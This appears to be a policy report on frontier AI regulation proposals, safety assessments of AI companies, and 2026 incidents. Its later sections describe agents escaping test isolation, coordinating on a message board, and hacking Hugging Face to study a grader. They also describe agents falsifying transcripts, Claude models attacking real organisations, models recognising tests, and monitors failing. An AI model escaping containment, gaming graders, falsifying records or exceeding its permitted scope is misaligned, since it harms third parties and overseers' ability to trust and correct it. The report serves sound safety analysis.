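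The terms improved in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are well chosen but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic's. He suspects that concern for trade secrets has weakened the promise at both companies.

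Financial ties are another difficulty. Before METR arrived, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The article also describes an open letter in which evaluators said that nobody embedded in a company should do other major business with it.

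Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way supervisors work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get bigger teams, rotating staff and procedures that have been examined for decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank supervisors also represent an authority that can punish the bank. METR can warn the public, but it can't stop a training run, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

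### Would the rules entrench the leading companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing this. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes a similar charge against Amodei's outline. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that only companies with large legal teams could afford to comply. He adds that Amodei, who writes at length about aligning AI, doesn't address how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

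Proposals usually address the burden on small companies by exempting them. Anthropic's framework from June covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Compliance would also take a larger share of revenue from a company that had just passed the threshold than from a much larger one. If it cost $25 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 5% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but 0.05% from one earning $50 billion.

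The charge is plausible for audits and paperwork but less so for the waiting period. Frontier companies would have to wait most often, which would give their rivals time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose a waiting period.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, whose reply UA.News summarises, says capture normally happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching the AI debate and distrusts the industry. That is a reasonable point about the essays, but some of the drafting has been less public. In October somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that only the Commerce Department could have sought to block a model's release, and only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion in damage. The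 department would also have had to persuade a federal judge. The draft would have overridden some state laws as well. After the leak, one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise it.

OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation has a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the thresholds or who would assess the models. If Congress passed only the detailed part, companies would escape state rules before any federal rules were working. Amodei's insistence on a federal minimum avoids this, provided Anthropic lobbies for it.

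Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it will. He likes much of the essay, but says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, the October draft, which did few of the things Amodei now recommends. Amodei has promised to make legislation on his five principles one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

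### Are they too weak to prevent loss of control?

Other critics think the five principles would fail even if Congress passed all of them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says the principles would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The calculation above partly supports him, since even a 90-day wait allows several generations a year.

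Mowshowitz worries about enforcement because he thinks a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed very little. Leading companies already test their models and use outside testers, so a law that required only this would change little unless bad results had consequences.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, go further and argue that approving models one at a time can't work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Approval might then make matters worse by giving government endorsement to what companies would have done anyway.

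Amodei's main answer is that slowing down now gives researchers time they can use well. In his September essay, he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The agency could also lengthen the waiting period if 90 days proved too short.

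This is a good argument for slowing down, but it only partly answers Westover and Sheffield, because researchers may use the extra time well and still not know whether the next model is safe. Their objection holds if the agency has to prove danger, but not if the company has to prove that its safeguards are adequate, because the company could not then proceed under that uncertainty. An agency could still be convinced too easily, but it would at least have the power to refuse approval.

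### A conditional treaty

American law wouldn't bind developers in other countries, but the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would extend similar powers internationally. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed the treaty, and Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten set it out in a 2025 review of proposed AI agreements. Developers that use more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

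Unlike MIRI's agreement, which would forbid large training runs from the start, this one would let them continue until the institutes objected. Governments might find it easier to sign because they would give up nothing unless the danger became real, and those that think the danger remote would expect the limits never to apply. Verification would be about as hard as under MIRI's agreement, since the institutes would still have to find every large run.

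The condition is also the proposal's weak point, because the institutes have to recognise the danger in time. Suppose one large training run in ten would produce a model that could escape human control, and audits catch four out of five of these. One run in fifty would then be dangerous and still pass. Over ten independent runs, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is about 18%. Better audits would reduce this risk, as would a rule to stop any run whose audit is inconclusive.

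### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence in the United States. It would also immediately pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safety rules and a review process. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

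People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The government could also dissolve a company that broke it, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill's summary also covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models meet this broader definition. Because the bill includes prison terms, Congress would need to make the definition much more precise.

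The bill is stricter than Amodei's outline because its pause begins before anybody has found a dangerous model. But it is narrower than MIRI's proposal because it would bind only the United States at first. It would make international agreements and export controls official policy, but the American pause wouldn't wait for other countries to join. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states therefore applies more strongly to this bill than to a treaty.

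The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress in which Sanders and Casar introduced it. They wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won the November elections, and Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so they would have to reintroduce it then. Trump could veto the bill, and the day before its introduction he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

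## How far do independent assessments find labs from stricter standards?

Most of these proposals assume that companies' safety practices fall far short, and two nonprofits have tried to measure by how much. The Future of Life Institute has experts grade the companies twice a year, and SaferAI has scored their published frameworks against common practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company came close to full marks in either assessment.

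### The AI Safety Index

In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute's staff collected the evidence, mainly company documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered.

Each reviewer graded the areas they knew best and decided how to weight each indicator. The Institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them for each area. The overall score is the average of the six area scores.

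| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The letters hide how close some results were. The Institute seems to round down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. (One passage in the Index gives OpenAI a C+ anyway.)

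The last column matters most for the debate about stricter standards. It covers each company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The best mark was a D+. The Institute writes that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but makes the result sound better than it was. The reviewers thought even the top three companies had no explicit strategy and owed their lead to their research. One judged Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised the reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because detecting a dangerous tendency does not prevent it.

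Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall score. The rest includes privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content and military contracts. Without existential safety, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B-, so the overall grades are a weak measure of the danger of losing control of AI.

The reviewers also objected that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, when any harm from that use could already have happened. The Index also reports that no company ran uplift trials on the flagship models the Institute selected. Anthropic did run such trials on Claude Mythos Preview, so the reviewers either graded a different model or overlooked those trials.

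Grades fell by at least one step for four of the eight companies the Institute had also graded in December 2025, and only Meta's rose. The reviewers particularly criticized the weaker promises to pause. But the Institute had added two indicators and one reviewer since the previous edition, so a small change in a grade doesn't necessarily mean the company behaved differently.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

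Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed only what twelve developers had promised in their safety frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, including whether the company has a senior executive in charge of risk. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

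Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a developer would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk to accept, and setting thresholds to match | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
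| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers got the best mark. For example, G42 promises outside audits every year, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find it easier to make promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

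The ceilings differ because some practices are more mature than others. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so an AI company that lacks them has mostly chosen not to adopt them. Nobody has an equally mature method for estimating how likely a frontier model is to cause a catastrophe, and a company that copied all its rivals' best practices in this area would still score only 39%. A numerical risk limit would require the most in this same area, so a regulator that imposed one would have to do more than tell every company to copy the best current practices.

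Three areas were weak almost everywhere:

- Nine of the twelve frameworks contained no commitment to look for kinds of risk that the company had not already listed, and the other three barely mentioned the idea.
- No company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. xAI had one of the clearer definitions, in terms of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but it did not give a probability or cover loss of control.
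- The median score was 6% for measures that would give positive evidence against loss of control. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both made some of their commitments vaguer. xAI had promised to let outside teams test its safeguards, but in its new version it said only that it might give such teams fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of "substantially accelerating" progress, but removed the number. It also stopped naming the internal councils that would review its decisions. Neither company clearly justified such changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

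These percentages are based on whether a company has made certain commitments, not on how good those commitments are. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a framework is a third of the way to being safe, and a company could score well even if it set its thresholds far too high.

### What is known about the safeguards themselves

Neither assessment tested whether safeguards work, and the *International AI Safety Report* mostly finds that evidence of this is missing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. Models change quickly, and researchers have few chances to study safeguards under realistic conditions.

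The update reports developers' own tests of prompt injection on models released up to July 2025. In these attacks, an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate had been falling, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and an attacker with a hundred attempts would get through at least once 99.9% of the time.

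Companies therefore combine several safeguards, but these can fail together. In September, a UN scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio reviewed the Hugging Face break-in and found that network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the response had all failed at once, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel considered it an open question whether today's safeguards will work once AI agents can understand and plan around them.

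Open-weight models are even harder to protect. Before releasing a model, some developers try to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than a hundred examples reversed this. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems more durable.

The evidence on frameworks is thinner. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of the same document, notes that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed and that outsiders find it hard to verify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reliable testing before release has become harder over the past year, so companies could miss dangerous capabilities. The report also finds that developers often keep key information to themselves, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety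 Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

### How far to trust the assessors

The Future of Life Institute calls its Index impartial but also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Institute's statement calling for that ban. A company trying to build superintelligence could hardly endorse the statement, however carefully it worked. Another indicator is whether the company answered the Institute's survey.

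The effect on the grades is probably small. The statement is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights it would account for a sixtieth of the overall score. Going from the lowest possible mark to the highest on it would then change the overall score by about 0.07 points. That could change a letter in a borderline case such as Anthropic's, but not turn a C into an A. The indicator has no direct effect on the existential safety grades because it belongs to a different area.

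The choice of reviewers matters more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of them, including Russell and Krueger, share serious concerns about advanced AI. Both have argued for stricter standards. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers who want stricter rules gave lower marks.

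If all seven reviewers graded existential safety and three of them marked every company a full letter too low, correcting the error would add 0.43 points and raise the best companies from a D+ to between a C- and a C. The reviewers' views could therefore have noticeably affected the grades, but only a much larger bias could have hidden a good performance.

SaferAI has a stake in the criteria it used. They come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. SaferAI favours numerical risk estimates, so a framework without them was bound to lose marks. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. If governance didn't count, G42 would fall to fifth and OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, though the top score would still be only 33%.

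Other assessors rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, an independent project that also considered companies' research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The low ratings overall are more reliable than the order, since none of these assessors thinks any company is doing well.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the assessments are not fully independent. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, although its own reviewers chose the grades. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who co-wrote the study, led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Russell was one of that report's senior advisers. But the report makes no policy recommendations, and it had a much wider group of reviewers, including people nominated by more than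 30 countries and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

Both groups of assessors relied heavily on what companies chose to publish, so a careful company that publishes little may look worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. The Institute says it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true. It also could not assess how well companies protect their weights, because they rarely disclose this. Stelling and colleagues describe the opposite problem in their study, where xAI kept its credit for promising to share its evaluation results even though it released Grok 4 without a model card, the equivalent of a system card.

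Stelling and colleagues defend relying on documents by arguing that a company should make such commitments in public, since outsiders can't hold it to promises they have never seen. They call their criteria "aspirational" and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose a demanding benchmark because governments and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also published their reasons for all 780 marks, so a company can challenge any mark it disagrees with.

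The Institute relies more on its reviewers to defend its assessment. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It asked them to grade companies against fixed standards rather than rank them, and it published the evidence it gave them. Because the reviewers' grades are confidential, this defence is harder to check than SaferAI's. The Institute openly aims to put pressure on companies' reputations, and Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies.

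Mistral, which came last in the Index, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. This is a fair point about some safeguards, since a developer can't monitor a model running on somebody else's computers, but it does not explain why Mistral has no framework. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit and had not published one.

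Both assessments are also somewhat out of date. The SaferAI study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the general promise to pause. The Index covers the 2026 rewrite but not the changes OpenAI made after the summer's incidents. The Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it began, and OpenAI's November rules require that assessment. Anthropic has not followed the Institute's advice to restore its promise to pause.

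### Four standards side by side

The table compares current practice with the stricter standards on the five questions from the first section. The safety case and the risk limit share a column.

| | Current practice | Safety case with risk limit | Proof | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The company's tests suggest a dangerous ability | The developer wants to train, use or release a model | The developer wants to run a sufficiently powerful system | A training run or chip cluster exceeds a set size |
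| Who must prove what? | Staff argue that the safeguards are good enough | The developer shows that the risk is below the limit | The developer proves that the system meets a formal specification | No safety argument justifies a run above the ceiling, apart from listed exceptions |
| How much risk does it tolerate? | The company accepts what it considers reasonable | The regulator sets a maximum probability of harm | The specification sets the maximum, which may be zero | The ceiling stays below the level at which its designers expect danger |
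| Who decides? | The company's executives decide | A regulator decides, ideally with independent reviewers | A program checks the proof after people approve the assumptions | The American and Chinese governments decide together |
| What if the developer falls short? | The company adds safeguards, delays or explains why it is going ahead | The developer waits until its case is good enough | The system does not run | The run is illegal, and governments may use force as a last resort |

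The two assessments mainly measure the distance between the first two columns. A company could get full marks from SaferAI without proving anything mathematically, and would still break MIRI's proposed law if its next model were large enough.

Several of SaferAI's criteria closely match the second column. No framework scored above 10% for setting a risk limit, which states the acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for showing that its safeguards would keep the risk within such a limit, and half of the companies scored 10% or less. Four companies reached 50% for promising to stop if their safeguards proved inadequate, including Anthropic, whose score was for a policy it has since replaced. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since given METR freedom from such interference,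 but under a separate arrangement.

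## What do tests and incidents show about current safeguards?

The assessors mostly graded what companies had written down. The events of 2026 are better evidence of how safeguards perform. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code to prove it.

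As the main safeguard, OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a closed environment without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the filters that protect its commercial products. It also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The isolation failed when agents found previously unknown flaws in the software around them, reached the internet and set up a shared message board. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of the company's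 servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. OpenAI's automatic grader did not check how they got the codes, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores. But the agents had concluded that the grader would check, and METR found that they attacked mainly to learn how it worked.

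Training had made this behaviour more likely, even though developers rely on training to teach models to respect limits. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to use and sometimes earned a reward for it.

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The table follows OpenAI's own account.

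| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled an outage in July did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
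| 5 July | A shared service had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

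The June alert came two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Staff already knew that the agents were communicating and using a shared service to reach other parts of the network, so they could have stopped to investigate without better technology. Hugging Face caught the attack itself. It disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source, as The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

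### Would the missing safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI thinks its safeguards would have helped a great deal. It tested its current monitors on the July records and found that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

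These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, using monitoring methods it had improved after learning what the agents had done. A monitor that recognises this attack in hindsight might miss a different one. METR could not check either result because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

A hundredfold reduction per agent can also achieve less than it seems when many agents run at once. A single agent set up the main message board. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 agents run independently and each has a 1 in 100 chance of doing something similar. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10,000 still leaves an 86% chance that at least one agent does it.

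Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and many of the agents aimed to falsify theirs. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some false entries, all of them small and obvious experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR had not seen that claim when it published, and neither account explains the difference. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but a person who relied on the same records could still be misled.

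### The break-ins by Claude, Muse and Gemini

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own past test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

Isolation should again have been the safeguard, but Claude did not have to bypass it. Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had also switched off its usual filters and monitoring. The earliest incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

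Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The three models involved responded differently as signs appeared that this was false:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into one company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems then ran. It reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself back into the conclusion that everything was simulated.
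- An unreleased research model broke into one company, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes the network connection, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the model continued after recognising what it was doing.

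Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would include about 43 break-ins, and companies run enough tests for that to matter. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

KTVU reports that Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company. The contractor Irregular was also running that test, and a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Two competing labs had therefore relied on the same contractor to contain their models, which is another possible source of common-cause failure.

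In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. It used passwords it had guessed or found in public sources, so better containment of the test would have mattered more than any limit on the model's skill. Google disclosed the attacks in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

### Models that recognise tests

Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a test. Researchers more often worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better because of it.

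*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the September 2025 paper on the scheming work by OpenAI and Apollo Research mentioned earlier, shows how this can distort a safety result. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often showed that they recognised they were being tested, and in further experiments this recognition itself made covert behaviour less common.

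Some of the improvement may therefore not hold outside tests. As a hypothetical example, if the trained o3 had recognised 90% of the tests and never misbehaved in those, it would have misbehaved in 4% of the rest, ten times the measured rate.

More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise, but they may also lead a model to attack a real company by mistake. Anthropic points out that hacking tests commonly include lifelike details, so a model can't be sure a target is real just because it looks real. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such instructions would help prevent similar accidents, but they wouldn't stop a model that ignores its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did. ExploitGym's instructions allowed the agents to use only one specific flaw in each task, and the agents discussed this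 limit at length while looking for ways round it.

### Reading what models write before they act

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch bad intentions before they show in the model's actions. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that this can work. The agents wrote openly about cheating, about the attack being outside their task and about whether to go ahead. METR found that even the agents most interested in falsifying their records showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so the models had little reason to learn to hide it.

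OpenAI has since made the method one of its main safeguards. Besides Astra, it now covers every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. But OpenAI has also found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. The company is therefore relying more on this safeguard as it becomes less dependable in Astra, the model it considers Critical in cybersecurity.

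Someone also has to read the transcripts. METR's team had about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, the copy's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the copies' work but was not confident that it would have detected them. Labs that use AI to monitor AI face the same difficulty, although flagging particular actions is easier than explaining a whole incident.

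### What went right

The known harm was small for an attack of this size. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company closed the weaknesses and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

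A minority of the agents refused to take part. Some left the message board after recognising that the others were attacking real systems, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

A safeguard that works may also hinder people defending against an AI system. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the incident with commercial AI models, the models' filters could not distinguish its staff from attackers, so it had to run GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. Filters this strict can also hinder attackers.

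The companies also told the public a good deal. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had reported to it, then informed the affected organisations. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistakes and gave METR more than a thousand transcripts. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI also revised its early statements, for example by adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services.

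This openness was voluntary, and it is hard to know how much remains undiscovered. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of the most serious. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own tests found no agents hacking third parties. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whose agent attacked them. In September the evaluator Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website that resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them.

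Anthropic's assessment of its newer models is also fairly reassuring. It rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Both ratings are Anthropic's own overall judgement, not a measured probability. The July break-ins are consistent with a low rating, because a model can cause accidents in a badly configured test without pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of such aims in the runs it described.

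Some evidence suggests that AI can help repair such faults. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers (AI systems that design and run experiments themselves) mitigated all ten target failures. If the method keeps working, safety research could speed up along with the rest of AI development. But ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about a quarter, by the calculation used earlier for clean tests. The study also began with failures that somebody had already chosen, whereas OpenAI's leaders did not realise in early July that they had a problem with agents communicating.

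### Two readings of the incidents

The more worrying interpretation of the incidents is that safeguards fail under pressure. OpenAI had tested its isolation, but capable agents still got through it, and staff then underestimated the alerts. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said it showed that loss-of-control incidents are now possible.

The milder reading is that companies caught these failures while the stakes were low. They had deliberately removed most of the protections that their customers' models have, they had not yet learned to treat the tests themselves as dangerous, and no lasting damage is publicly known. On this reading, the failures were ordinary engineering mistakes that engineers can correct.

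The two readings lead to different predictions about more capable models.

| | If safeguards fail under pressure | If these were early, correctable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Models find unknown flaws faster than companies can close them | Escapes become rare once companies secure tests as carefully as products |
| The models' own restraint | Longer and harder tasks bring more attempts to break the rules | Better training makes models stop, as Anthropic's newest one did |
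| Detection | Reasoning becomes harder to read, and monitors miss more | Monitors cover every test, and staff react within minutes |
| Harm | It grows with the models' abilities and access | It stays small because staff intervene early |

The evidence on restraint is mixed. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, which is a bad sign if companies want models that can work alone for weeks. But OpenAI can change the training that rewarded this persistence. It now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teaches them to distrust instructions from other agents.

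The escape on 20 September, which led OpenAI to pause for 11 days, was the first real test of the repairs. OpenAI had been strengthening its isolation for two months by then, so the escape supports the more worrying prediction about containment. OpenAI paused on the day of the escape, whereas in July the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before it stopped the tests. This faster response supports the milder prediction about detection.

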